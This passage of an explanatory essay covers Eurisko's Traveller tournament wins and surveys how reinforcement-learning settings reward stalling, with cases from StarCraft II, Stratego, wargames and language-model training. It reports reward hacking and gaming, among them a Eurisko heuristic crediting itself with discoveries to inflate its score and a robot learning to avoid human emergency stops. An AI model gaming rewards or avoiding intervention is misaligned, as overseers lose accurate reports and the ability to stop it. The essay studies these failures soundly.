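Housman complained that some games had gone on for more than 400 turns without a conclusion, and that tournament play had reached 550 rounds with no result. He did not say who played these games, but they were probably not Lenat's tournament battles, most of which lasted only minutes. Other players had therefore probably produced the kind of stalemate that Lenat had only threatened. Housman linked the 400-turn games to missiles, which weighed nothing, cost nothing and never ran out. Other games got through only three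 rounds in five hours.

Several of the proposals would have affected a player who relied on an unhittable ship:

| Proposal | Effect on the tactic | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| No repairs | The ship survives, but the fleet behind it cannot recover | In force for later tournaments, according to Lenat |
| A roll of 12 on two dice always hits a fighter | Each shot has a 1 in 36 chance of hitting | Tested in consolation rounds |
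| The side that has lost the smaller share of its fleet's value wins | A fleet reduced to its lifeboats loses | Tested in consolation rounds |
| Thirty minutes per turn | None, because the number of turns stays unlimited | Tested in consolation rounds |
| A limited supply of missiles | Helps the ship, because attackers run out | Tested in consolation rounds |
| A limit of thirty turns | Play stops, and the score decides the winner | Discussed, but only a reader's comment mentions it |

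Under the hit rule, an enemy would have had about an even chance of hitting a lifeboat at least once in 25 shots. One reader wanted to go further and let a lucky roll lead to another roll with a bonus, so that no ship would be unkillable.

Scoring by damage would have hurt the tactic most. Under this system, players add up the value of a fleet's losses, including abandoned ships and damage to working ships, and divide it by the fleet's cost. The fleet with the lower percentage wins. A fleet reduced to seven Wasps would have lost more than 99% of its value. But the system can settle an unfinished game only if something stops play, and a time limit per turn does not end the game. The reader who raised the thirty-turn limit asked whether the organisers would use it or rely on real time alone. At thirty minutes a turn, thirty turns would take 15 hours, so a five-hour session would have needed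 a lower limit or faster turns.

Housman wrote that he had tested all the modifications in consolation rounds and that they were extremely well received. He planned to keep using them there in 1982 and move them into regular play once they were officially adopted. In his article, Lenat confirms the ban on repair but does not mention a turn limit, a new scoring system or a guaranteed chance to hit. He adds that the 1982 rules made large weapons much cheaper and that the 1983 rules were going to eliminate drop tanks.

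Some of the differences between the years probably had nothing to do with Lenat. According to *Note to Self*, the game's booklet set out the conditions for the 1981, 1982 and 1983 tournaments, and the permitted technology level seems to have risen by one each year. A player who wanted to win in 1982 would have needed a new design anyway.

### The second win

The 1982 tournament took place at the University of Maryland in Baltimore. Many of Eurisko's best designs were now illegal or useless, but most of its general heuristics about the game still applied. Most ships in the new fleet were very fast and had no armour, whereas the 1981 ships had been slow and heavily armoured. Lenat writes that other players jeered at the new fleet, as they had at the first. The heuristic about nearly extreme choices also led to a type of ship with practically no defences, which had a key role. In the final,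 the opponent resigned without firing a shot because of these ships.

Lenat does not explain why they were so threatening. The 1981 threat depended on repair, which was now banned, so the second win must have had a different basis. Pete speculates that the fleet relied on agility to choose the range of each exchange, and that Lenat destroyed his own damaged ships so that they would not slow the rest down. Neither Pete nor the blogger behind *Note to Self* has been able to find a list of the 1982 ships.

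Lenat told Johnson that the organisers announced the final rules only a week or so before the tournament. He said that in the first year this would have been too little time for the program to find a winning design. But he may have been partly prepared, since Housman's draft was in his files by February.

According to the same interview, the organisers were very unhappy about the second win and "basically asked us not to compete again". They said they would discontinue the tournaments if Lenat entered and won in 1983, and he stayed away. The request probably came after October 1982, because Lenat was still looking forward to the 1983 competition in the article he revised that month. This account is Lenat's alone, without the organisers' side.

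Lenat writes that the 1981 victory made Eurisko the top-ranked player in the United States. But *Note to Self* lists three national tournaments for the game that year, in California, New Jersey and Wisconsin, with three different winners and no play-off between them.

### How much the program did

Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and Eurisko about 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. By his account, Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the significance of most of them, while he recognised the significance of the others and removed mistakes that would have wasted a lot of time.

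Even 40% may be generous. The runner-up in 1981 had a similar but less extreme fleet, and nothing in Lenat's account suggests that the runner-up had a discovery program. If a person could arrive at heavy armour and few large weapons unaided, Eurisko was not essential for that part of the design. Even without clever heuristics, any program that could run thousands of battles would have given its owner a great advantage over people who had to roll dice. One contributor to Pete's thread reads a published account of the fleet as saying that the drop tanks were Lenat's own idea.

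The lifeboat is better evidence for the program's contribution, because the runner-up had nothing like it. Eurisko produced the lifeboat, kept it and then found another ship that could destroy it. But Lenat himself told his opponent about the endless cycle of withdrawal and repair, and he does not say whether the program had simulated that cycle. Eurisko may have found only that a lifeboat prevents defeat, and Lenat may have worked out how to turn a draw into a win.

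Eurisko's records cannot settle the matter, because its scores were not always reliable. In another part of the project, one heuristic's score quickly rose almost to the maximum. Lenat eventually found that the heuristic was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a new conjecture scored well. To prevent this, he had to make some of the program's code inaccessible to its heuristics.

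In a 2009 *New Yorker* article, Malcolm Gladwell quotes Lenat describing the fleet as a huge number of small boats with powerful weapons, no defence and no mobility. This contradicts the 1983 article, which describes the 1981 ships as heavily armoured, with small weapons. After almost thirty years, Lenat may have confused the 1981 fleet with the 1982 one. The 1982 ships had no armour, though they were mobile. The printed list of ships and Johnson's profile both support the 1983 article.

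Accounts of the lifeboat differ. Lenat calls the one in the simulated battle unarmoured, and Johnson describes the tournament version as unarmed. But the printed list shows the Wasp with the same armour code as the main battleships and a battery of missiles. It also lists seven Wasps, whereas the article mentions only one such ship. The design may have changed between its discovery and the tournament. Every version has the high agility that made the ship hard to hit.

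For four decades, nobody could check Eurisko's code because Lenat never released it and said he had not kept a copy. White_Flame describes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* how it was found in November 2023. Lenat's death that year lifted the password protection on his old files in a Stanford archive, and a search for file names from his doctoral thesis led to them. Another programmer, seveno4, has since published a version in *EURISKO* that runs on a modern revival of the original programming environment.

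That does not yet replicate the tournament result. The archive contains files related to *Traveller*, but they are scattered among the others. In 2024, a forum post titled *eurisko lives* reported that the people restoring the program had promised to release the *Traveller* material later. With it, someone could test whether Eurisko finds the lifeboat again, and whether a simple random search using the same battle simulator finds it too. The test would still lack Lenat's decisions each morning about which heuristics to keep.

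## How training settings can reward delay

Eurisko's lifeboat worked because of *Traveller*'s rules. An agent trained by reinforcement learning can also learn to delay or rush because of its training settings. The people who train it choose how to calculate its return, which is its total reward from a given moment on. Some choices make the return higher when the agent delays, even if the game's rules don't reward delay.

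### Discounting

Most training multiplies each reward by a discount factor, γ, once for every step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.99, a loss scored −1 counts as −0.90 if it is 10 steps away and −0.37 if it is 100 steps away. An agent that is bound to lose therefore gets a higher return by losing later, even if a tie is impossible.

Sometimes the designer wants the agent to delay. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the example of a cart that must balance a pole. The reward is −1 when the pole falls and 0 at all other times, so with discounting the agent does best by postponing the fall as long as possible. In a wargame, discounting penalties in the same way rewards stalling.

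Suppose Red again has a 20% chance of winning a battle, so fighting is worth −0.6, but this time it will certainly lose if it runs away. Without discounting, running is worth −1, so Red should fight. But with γ = 0.99, a certain defeat 51 steps away is worth −0.599, so training would favour running for 51 steps and then losing, rather than fighting with a 20% chance of winning.

Discounting gives the stronger side an incentive to attack early, even when a slower plan would win more often. Suppose Blue can rush the enemy and win 70% of the time at step 20, or besiege it and win 90% of the time at step 150. The siege is better under the rules. But if a win scores +1, a defeat scores −1, and defeats come at the same steps as wins, a discount factor of γ = 0.99 gives the rush an expected discounted reward of 0.33 and the siege only 0.18.

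*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) explains that discounting by γ is equivalent to giving the game a probability of 1 − γ of stopping at each step, whatever the agent does. This helps explain both effects. At γ = 0.99, an agent that delays certain defeat by 100 steps has a 63% chance that this imaginary ending comes first.

The effect depends on the number of steps, which may be much larger than the number of turns. If an agent gives ten orders a turn and each order is a step, a loss 30 turns away is 300 steps away and counts as only −0.05.

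Setting γ to 1 removes this motive. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent that tracks rewards and norm violations separately. For tasks of limited length, the paper recommends γ = 1 for the violations, because with a lower value the agent would give too little weight to violations that are distant but inevitable.

However, there are practical reasons to keep the horizon short. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) argues that a longer horizon lets errors build up in the agent's estimates and can make the best action harder to learn even if those estimates are perfect. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained web-browsing agents with different step limits. With a limit of 20, the agents interacted for longer but learned more slowly, because it was harder to work out which actions had earned the reward. The paper's method therefore raises the limit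 during training. But *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that training on short segments ignores what happens in the rest of the game.

Training can reward delay even at γ = 1, because of how the algorithm processes the reward. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on four olympiad mathematics problems that it consistently failed to solve, so every answer earned −0.5. Their algorithm, PPO, adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called the loss, which is averaged over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer. A common setting also makes the final penalty count less for tokens far from the end. By their analysis, the loss from a wrong answer is then roughly inversely proportional to its length in tokens, so an answer ten times as long has about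 a tenth of the loss. In the experiment, the loss fell as the answers grew longer.

They also trained the model on four unsolvable problems with a different algorithm, GRPO, and its answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, whereas the first algorithm had made them longer. GRPO scores each answer relative to other answers to the same problem, so if all of them fail, the reward gives no signal. That left only a penalty for departing from the original model, which was probably smaller for short answers.

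### Penalties and bonuses for each step

One way to discourage delay is to penalize the agent for every step. Sutton and Barto's chapter mentions using a reward of −1 per step to make a robot leave a maze quickly. This works in the maze because the robot can stop the penalties only by escaping, but an agent in a wargame can also stop them by losing.

The table shows the totals with a charge of 0.01 per step and no discounting.

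| Result | Score for the result | Charges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at step 10 | −1 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Tie at step 200 | 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Win at step 250 | +1 | −2.5 | −1.5 |

Losing quickly can give a higher total reward than a slow tie or even a slow win. With a penalty of c per step, a loss at step m beats a tie at step n if c(n − m) > 1. The designer can prevent this by keeping the total penalty for the longest possible game below 1, or less than 0.005 per step if that game is 200 steps.

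*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves an extreme version of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. "Death" means that the agent receives no more rewards, so death has a value of 0. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes any action that leads to certain immediate death. If none are negative, it avoids such actions.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses repeated at each step can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending. For example, if a wargame designer gives an agent a small reward for every turn it holds a town, the agent may earn more by prolonging the war.

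### Whether the agent can see the clock

An agent that sees only the map and has no memory must act the same way on turn 2 and turn 30 if the map looks the same. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a tiny game called Last Moment. The agent starts in a safe place, where waiting earns nothing. It can jump for a reward of 1, but it then lands in a trap and loses 1 on every later step. The best strategy is to wait until the last step and then jump, which is a last-turn attack. If the game has more than two steps, an agent that cannot see the clock can do no better than to never jump.

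A second game tests whether an agent can take more risks as time runs out. A car is stuck in a queue, nine places from an exit, and earns a reward only if it gets there in time. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving it forward. Overtaking has an 80% chance, but also a 10% chance of a crash that ends the game. Agents that could see the remaining time learned to adjust the risk to the time and distance left. Those that could not see it settled on fixed patterns, which varied with the random numbers used in training.

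Pardo and colleagues then ran PPO on 19 standard tasks with simulated robots, most of them limited to 1,000 steps, and repeated each run with 10 random seeds. They changed only the agent's inputs, adding the remaining time as a number between −1 and 1. This significantly improved performance and stability. With γ = 0.99, agents that weren't given the remaining time often performed as well at first but then stopped improving. With γ = 1, their training often broke down.

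On a task limited to 300 steps, a one-legged robot that could observe the time remaining learned to throw itself forward just before the end. It gained some distance, and the episode ended before the resulting fall could reduce its reward. When the robot could not observe the time and future rewards were not discounted (γ = 1), it learned to stand still and collect a bonus for staying upright. Different training settings on the same task therefore produced the equivalents of two wargame tactics, a last-turn attack and stalling.

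An agent that is not given the turn number can sometimes still tell how much time has passed. Pardo and colleagues note that other inputs, such as the distance travelled, may reveal this, and that an agent with memory may be able to keep track. In a wargame, an agent could roughly estimate the time from mounting losses.

Language models can also have trouble tracking time. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) told negotiating models the total time at the start and showed some of them the remaining time on every turn. Across 100 negotiations for each combination of model, deadline and condition, the models that saw the remaining time did better. *Timely Machine* (2026) trained a model to check the remaining time with a tool. With the time budget cut by a quarter, the trained model finished more tasks on time than a comparable model without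 this training.

Training a model under a limit may not teach it to meet a deadline. *Engagement Process* (2026) compared a model rewarded only for correct answers within a stated budget with models rewarded for any correct answer within a fixed maximum length. All of them became more accurate when they had no budget to meet, but according to the paper, this does not imply that they can adapt to one.

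### Episodes that ended and episodes cut off

Trainers often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps even though the game could continue, for example to keep an agent from wandering in circles. The software has to distinguish a game that ended under its own rules from one that the trainer cut off. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* calls the first termination and the second truncation.

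Many agents learn from estimates of future reward, so it matters whether a game ended or the trainer cut it off. After each move, the software adjusts its estimate for the old position towards a target of r + γV, where r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor and V is the current estimate for the new position. When the game has ended, the target is r alone because no more reward can come. The target should still include γV if the trainer cut the game off, because play could have continued.

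Suppose a wargame continues until one side is eliminated, but the trainer cuts off each game at turn 30. At that point Red is almost certain to lose, and its position is worth −0.9. The training software should include that −0.9 in the learning target. If it instead treats the cut-off as the end of the game, it records 0, the same as a tie, and Red learns to hold out until turn 30, a limit that exists only in training.

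The opposite mistake occurs if the rules end the game at turn 30 but the software still adds γV, which credits the agent with rewards from a turn 31 that is never played. The foundation explains that a limit in the game's rules counts as termination, and that the agent needs to see how much time remains.

Pardo and colleagues compared the treatments on a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. Each move lowered the agent's score by 1, waiting left it unchanged, and episodes lasted at most three steps.

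| Treatment of the three-step limit | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| An ending, with the clock hidden | Head for the nearest prize, even without enough time to reach it |
| An ending, with the clock visible | Head for the nearest prize if there is time, otherwise wait |
| A cut-off | Head for the larger prize |

The last two agents both learned correctly, but for different games. An agent trained on cut-off episodes can also learn to play far beyond the cut-off. The one-legged robot, trained with the correct targets on 200-step episodes, learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

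Many programmers overlooked the distinction because Gym, a widely used library of training environments, reported both cases with a single signal, "done", and put the reason in a separate field. In July 2022, only one of the top four Google results for a tutorial on a common algorithm handled the difference correctly, according to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*. Gym version 0.26 and its successor, Gymnasium, replaced "done" with two signals, "terminated" and "truncated". The developers deliberately made the change incompatible with old code so that old programs would not keep running with the same mistake.

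*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the separate treatment as standard practice for its class of algorithms. *rl-triton* (2026), a package of fast training routines, also distinguishes a third case, in which a batch of recorded data ends mid-episode.

The mistake can still make an agent fail. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes a robot that a human expert could stop in an emergency. When the software treated each stop as a true ending, the robot learned to avoid being stopped, and its success rate collapsed. This happened even though the researchers had set the added reward to zero, because a stop prevented the robot from collecting any later rewards, and that loss outweighed everything else. The researchers fixed the problem by marking the stops as truncations.

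Another solution is to let the simulation run past the nominal limit. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a formula for how many extra steps make the missing rewards negligible. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the formula requires 459 extra steps to bring the possible error below 1.

### Unfinished answers from language models

A similar problem arises when trainers teach language models to reason, because they cut off answers at a maximum length. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which initially cut off around 40% of answers. The team tested whether to count unfinished answers as failures or leave them out of the scoring.

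When the team left out unfinished answers, the share of such answers rose steadily and overall training accuracy fell, although accuracy on finished answers improved. The report calls this apparent "reward hacking", meaning the model raised its score without doing the task better. A likely reason is that a wrong answer lowered the score and an unfinished one did not, which is the same incentive that a game-playing agent has to stall for a tie. Counting unfinished answers as failures shortened the average answer from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, and accuracy was comparable when the model was later allowed longer answers.

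*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in models that write code. The more unfinished answers the researchers excluded, the faster the models' answers grew towards the limit. They got the best results by excluding only some unfinished answers and keeping all those that had begun to repeat themselves.

Counting every unfinished answer as a failure also punishes sound reasoning that was cut off by the length limit. *DAPO* (2025) found that excluding unfinished answers made training more stable. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), excluding them helped at a limit of 8,000 tokens, made almost no difference at 24,000 and did harm at 32,000. The 8,000-token result conflicts with Skywork's at the same limit, so the best treatment probably depends on the model and the problems as well as the limit.

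### Added rewards that leave the best play unchanged

A win or loss may come only after hundreds of steps, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. In their chapter, Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved which added rewards are safe. The designer gives every position s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and a move from s to s′ earns the extra reward

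F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The same strategies are optimal with or without these extra rewards. Any other kind of added reward can change the best strategy in some games.

The proof works because the extra rewards cancel. After n steps, their discounted total is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting position and sₙ is the position reached. If the game never ends and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero. The second term depends only on the starting position, which the agent cannot change.

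A two-line example, ignoring discounting, shows the difference:

- +1 for entering a village, 0 for leaving: each trip in and out earns 1, so the agent can profit by going back and forth forever.
- +1 for entering a village, −1 for leaving: each trip in and out earns 0, so the agent gains nothing from repeating it.

Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) cite a 1998 experiment in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The researchers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

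*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that a time limit can break the guarantee, because γⁿΦ(sₙ) does not vanish if the game stops after n steps. If holding a town has a potential of 1, an agent can enter it on the last turn and keep almost the whole bonus, whether or not the town affects the result. The standard solution is to set the potential of every final position to zero, so that the last step cancels the bonus. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that if a program learns the potentials, the designer has to impose this condition, because learning does not ensure it.

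If the trainer cuts the game off before it ends, the last position should keep its potential, Φ(sₙ). Klassen's slides show that shaping lowers the value of every position by exactly its potential, so the estimate of future reward at the cut-off is V(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ). Adding the leftover Φ(sₙ) gives V(sₙ), the correct value in the original game. But if the software treats the cut-off as the end of the game, it drops the estimate and the agent keeps Φ(sₙ) as a bonus.

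## Trained agents that delay until time expires

Few publications describe trained agents that run out the clock, and most of those give the behavior only a paragraph or two. The agents delayed for different reasons. Some were too weak to win and learned to avoid losing instead. Others had a reward under which fighting was likely to score worse than waiting, or faced a scripted opponent that they could outwait.

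### Ties when winning is out of reach

In 2017, DeepMind and Blizzard released software for training agents to play Blizzard's real-time strategy game StarCraft II. *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) describes the software and the first agents the researchers trained with it. A player wins by destroying all the opponent's buildings, which can take from a few minutes to an hour. In the experiment, the researchers stopped any game that reached 30 minutes and declared it a tie. Agents received +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, with no rewards earlier in the game.

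The opponent was the easiest of the game's ten built-in scripted players. Both sides played the Terrans, a faction whose buildings can take off and move. The agents acted about three times a second, or roughly 5,400 times in a full game, and each training run lasted 600 million actions. The researchers tried three network designs and trained each one 100 times with different settings.

None of the agents learned to win a game. The most successful one avoided constant losses by lifting its buildings out of the enemy's range, which made it difficult for the easy opponent to win within 30 minutes. Turning a loss into a tie raised the agent's reward as much as turning a tie into a win would have, and took far less skill. Even when the agent lost, a later loss reduced its return less than an early one because training discounted future rewards.

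The researchers added the 30-minute limit themselves. Without it, the opponent might eventually have reached the buildings, or the game might never have ended, as Lenat threatened in the *Traveller* final.

Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents on the score that StarCraft II shows players after a game, which adds up their resources, research, units and buildings. Mining raises this score, but building something leaves it unchanged because the new unit or building counts for as much as the resources spent on it. Most of these agents built nothing and left their starting workers to mine. They were passive for a different reason, since this reward did not depend on who won.

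Lack of skill contributed here too. In a smaller task that rewarded only the resources collected within a time limit, just one agent learned to increase its income by building more workers. It averaged 3,978 points, compared with 6,880 for a novice human player. Later agents learned to win at StarCraft II, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, in 2019.

A weak agent may also hide without gaining anything. In the research game Pommerman, up to four players lay bombs in a maze and try to be the last one standing. *Automated Gaming Pommerman* (2019) describes an agent that learned to stop laying bombs, find a corner between two walls and wait for three scripted opponents to eliminate themselves. The agent lost all five of its test games.

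### Penalties that make both sides cautious

In *MiniHedgemony*, a 2025 final project for a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, Wang and Soatto studied delay in an actual wargame. The game is a simplified version of Hedgemony, which the research organisation RAND designed to help defence planners think about how to divide limited resources between needs such as readiness and modernisation. An attacker and a defender choose their actions simultaneously for 20 turns. Each agent has a memory and receives 23 numbers describing its situation, including the game's progress, so it can probably tell when the end is near.

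Each side first trained for 150 million steps against a rule-based opponent. The two sides then entered a self-play league modelled on AlphaStar's, where they took turns training against a pool of saved earlier versions of the other side. The defender improved more slowly, so it trained for a further 20 million steps and the attacker for 10 million.

When rewards came directly from the game's rules, later versions consistently beat earlier ones over roughly 50 generations. The attacker's rating on the Elo scale, which originated in chess, rose from below 300 to nearly 1,600, and the defender's rose from about 1,000 to nearly 2,000.

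Wang and Soatto then tried two changes to the reward, hoping to produce distinct styles of play. One gave bad outcomes more weight, to imitate loss aversion, and the other penalized the agents for acting. Both changes led to passive play and more timeouts. In several of the failed runs, both sides learned to preserve their scores instead of competing for a decisive result.

Wang and Soatto measured this with the timeout rate, the share of games that reach the limit without a decision. They plot the rate for a loss-averse run, but in the text they call it only "high" and give no number. They think the game already rewarded caution, so the added penalties counted it twice.

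A simple calculation shows how loss aversion could produce this result. Suppose a win is worth +1, a timeout 0 and a loss −λ, and a side would win a decisive battle with probability p. Fighting is then worth p − λ(1 − p), which is positive only if

p > λ/(1 + λ).

With λ = 1, the threshold is one half, so only the weaker side does better by stalling. With λ = 2, the threshold is two thirds. If the stronger side then has a 60% chance of winning, fighting is worth −0.2 to it and −0.8 to the weaker side, so both do better by letting the game time out. Both sides can benefit from a timeout because the game is no longer zero-sum.

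A penalty for each action has a similar effect because, unlike a penalty for every step, it does not penalize waiting. If two evenly matched sides each lose 0.2 to action penalties over a decisive game, each can expect −0.2 from fighting and 0 from doing nothing.

The project does not show that the agents were responding to these incentives. Wang and Soatto had decided to compare playing styles only among agents that improved steadily, and the agents with added penalties never did. Their passivity could have been a sensible response to the new reward or a sign that training had failed. Training had also been unstable in an earlier version with no limit on how far the agents' behaviour could drift. Those agents improved, collapsed and only partly recovered. The report also does not give the size of the penalties, so readers cannot tell how strong the incentive to wait was.

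### Scores that make fighting a bad bargain

A US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Using Convolution Neural Networks to Develop Robust Combat Behaviors Through Reinforcement Learning* (Cannon and Goericke, 2021), provides the numbers that the Stanford project lacks. Cannon and Goericke trained agents to command Blue units on small hex maps. A game ended when one side had lost all its units or after a fixed number of turns, normally 20. Blue's score rose by 1 for each point of strength Red lost and fell by 2 for each point of strength Blue lost.

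They report that under this scoring, agents preferred to avoid the Red units altogether. In the simplest scenario, two Blue units attack one Red unit that never moves but shoots at anything next to it. By their figures, Blue loses 50 points of strength in a perfect attack and destroys Red's 100, for a score of 100 − 2 × 50 = 0. Blue can score the same by doing nothing for 20 turns, so it has no reason to attack. With two units on each side, even a perfect attack scores −50 or −100, so doing nothing is better.

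Staying away was therefore the right choice, given the score the agents were trained to maximise. To make them attack, Cannon and Goericke ignored all negative rewards in training and scaled the positive ones by the share of Blue's units still alive. In the scenario with two units on each side, all five agents then learned the attack that the thesis treats as optimal.

Another scenario added a city, a single urban hex that gave Blue a fixed bonus for every turn Blue ended with a unit there. Two Blue units again faced one stationary Red unit. The researchers set the bonus at 0, 20 or 60 points and trained five agents for 2 million steps at each value. The rewards in the table come from the thesis's figures for when Blue could reach the city.

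| City's value per turn | Reward for going straight to the city | Average reward for destroying Red first | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | All five destroyed Red and ignored the city |
| 20 | 200 | 240 | Three destroyed Red and then took the city; two went straight there |
| 60 | 600 | 520 | All five went straight to the city and left Red alone |

At 20 points, the two agents that went straight to the city earned 180 in testing, while the other three averaged about 240. Cannon and Goericke explain that those two settled on their plan early in training and explored too little to find the better one. At 60 points, going straight to the city was the best plan.

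They did not vary the length of the game in this scenario, but their figures show when it would matter. Blue can hold the city from turn 11 if it goes straight there. If it fights first, it arrives on turn 13 or turn 15, depending on which unit Red happens to shoot. For a city worth v points a turn and a game of N turns, with N at least 15, the average rewards are:

- straight to the city: (N − 10)v
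- Red first: 100 + (N − 13)v

The difference is 100 − 3v, which does not depend on N. Fighting first forfeits three turns of the bonus on average, however long the game lasts, so Blue should fight first if the city is worth less than about 33 points a turn. The turn limit would matter only in a very short game. If play stopped after turn 11, a 60-point city would score only once, and destroying Red for 100 points would be better if Blue could do it in time.

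The agents' willingness to fight also depended on the change to the training reward. Under the game's own scoring, which counts Blue's losses, destroying Red and then taking the 20-point city scores 110 or 120, while going straight to the city without being hit scores 200. By that measure, the three agents that learned the "optimal" plan did worse than an agent that got past Red and stayed in the city until time ran out.

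In a related experiment with a 24-point city, the researchers moved the city around the map. In one position, a Blue unit could occupy it from the first turn. All five agents learned to keep one unit there for the whole game, scoring 480 points, while the other unit did nothing and Red was left untouched. Whether this plan is degenerate depends on whether Blue was meant to hold the city or defeat the enemy.

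### Opponents that an agent can outwait

An agent can also run out the clock by exploiting a scripted opponent. DIAMBRA_AIArena, which develops a set of fighting-game environments, described online an agent that learned a sequence of moves to trick the computer's fighter into letting time expire. The developers had not added a reward for this, but the agent learned to do it because it led to a higher total reward.

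When another commenter asked whether the agent could have just stood still, DIAMBRA_AIArena replied that the opponent would then chase the character and kill it. So the agent had probably found a gap in the script between chasing and attacking. In most fighting games, the character with more health wins when time expires, so this would be a way to protect a lead, but the developers do not name the game or give its scoring rule. They also do not report how often the trick worked. They suggest using trained agents to find such loopholes in a game's scripted opponents before players do.

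In Pommerman, waiting can be sensible because the standard scripted player, SimpleAgent, seeks out opponents and sometimes blows itself up. *Accelerating Training in Pommerman with Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) mapped an agent's positions over 50 games against each of several scripted opponents. The agent stayed closer to home against SimpleAgent, but went out to hunt opponents that could not leave their own quarter of the map. Running down the clock would have been easier against those trapped opponents, so the agent seems to have been waiting to ambush SimpleAgent rather than stalling.

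The developers of *Skynet* (2019), a leading trained agent in the first Pommerman team competition, did not want it to rely on SimpleAgent's mistakes, so they trained it against players that never laid bombs and therefore could not kill themselves. Almost all games in which the agent failed to kill these players were draws, so it had to learn to corner and pursue them.

### Delay that costs a strong agent its wins

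A strong agent can also let time run out when it should be winning. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder et al., 2022) describes DeepNash, an agent that learned Stratego by self-play. In Stratego, two armies of 40 hidden pieces each try to capture the other's flag, and the game is a draw if too many moves pass without an attack. DeepNash won 42 of its 50 ranked matches against people on an online platform and reached third place.

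DeepNash often moved a piece back and forth between two squares to threaten a weaker piece, which kept retreating. The rules allow a limited amount of this, but threatening a piece doesn't count as attacking it, so the number of moves without an attack kept rising towards the limit for a draw. In some games against people, DeepNash drew this way when it could have won.

One of the developers' solutions was to change the clock that the agent saw. DeepNash receives a number r that rises from 0 after an attack to 1 when the game becomes a draw. In matches, they replaced it with

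r′ = 1 − (1 − r)².

When half the allowed moves have passed, the fraction used, r, is 0.5, but the agent sees 0.75, as if only a quarter of the moves were left. This was meant to make the agent attack sooner. A separate limit restricted how often it could repeat the same threat.

Long games were also risky for DeepNash because it chose its moves partly at random and sometimes gave a small probability to an obvious blunder. An opponent who knew this could exploit the game's length by avoiding attacks, making harmless moves and waiting for a mistake. If the chance of a blunder were 0.1% on each move, the chance of at least one would be about 10% over 100 moves and 63% over 1,000. A game of Stratego can last 2,000 moves, or 1,000 per player. Perolat and colleagues removed most of this risk by ruling out any move to which the agent gave a probability below 3%.

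### What a timeout rate can show

A high timeout rate alone does not mean an agent is stalling. In the naval thesis's largest scenario, 12 Blue units attacked 6 Red ones with a limit of 30 turns. One agent was usually too slow to finish before time ran out, but by then it had destroyed most of Red's force and taken the city.

Timeouts can also become more common because both players improve. *GameSmith* (2026) reports that on three small games, models trained by self-play drew about 10% of the time at first and 25–31% by the end. It describes this as expected when models learn a few simple games well enough to draw them, as people do with tic-tac-toe. Very basic players can also draw often. *Pommerman* (2018) puts a SimpleAgent's chance of winning against three identical opponents at about 20%, so roughly a fifth of games among the four must end without a winner.

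*Reinforcement Learning as a Rehearsal for Planning in Air Battle Management (RLAR)* (Banerjee, 2023) trained agents on MicroRTS for the US Air Force. A win earned 1,000 points and a loss −1,000, while a game still undecided after 3,000 steps earned 50 plus a score for the final position. A losing agent could therefore score much higher by holding out until the step limit, but Banerjee does not report any stalling. After self-play training, the agent beat a former competition runner-up in many games that it had drawn before.

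Some researchers leave draws out of the win rate, which can hide delay. *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat* (2023) tested simulated fighter aircraft in sets of 1,000 games, counting a game as a tie if both aircraft survived to the end. One agent won 726 games, lost 99 and tied 175. The paper gives the agent's success rate as 0.88, which matches 726 wins out of 825 decided games. The agent won 73% of all 1,000 games. The paper does not say whether either aircraft was avoiding combat in the ties.

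Counting draws matters more against a careful opponent. *Skynet* won about 70% of its games against a team of SimpleAgents, but only around 10% against a more cautious scripted team when its developers counted draws. Perolat and colleagues also excluded some draws when they tested DeepNash against older Stratego programs. Several of these programs broke the rules against repetition, so the researchers allowed repeated moves and discarded any match that ended in an endless loop.

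### Exploits and weak agents

Researchers can better distinguish an exploit from weak play by checking whether the agent had a realistic way to do better and whether the delay raised its reward.

| Case | Was a win within reach? | Effect of the delay | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
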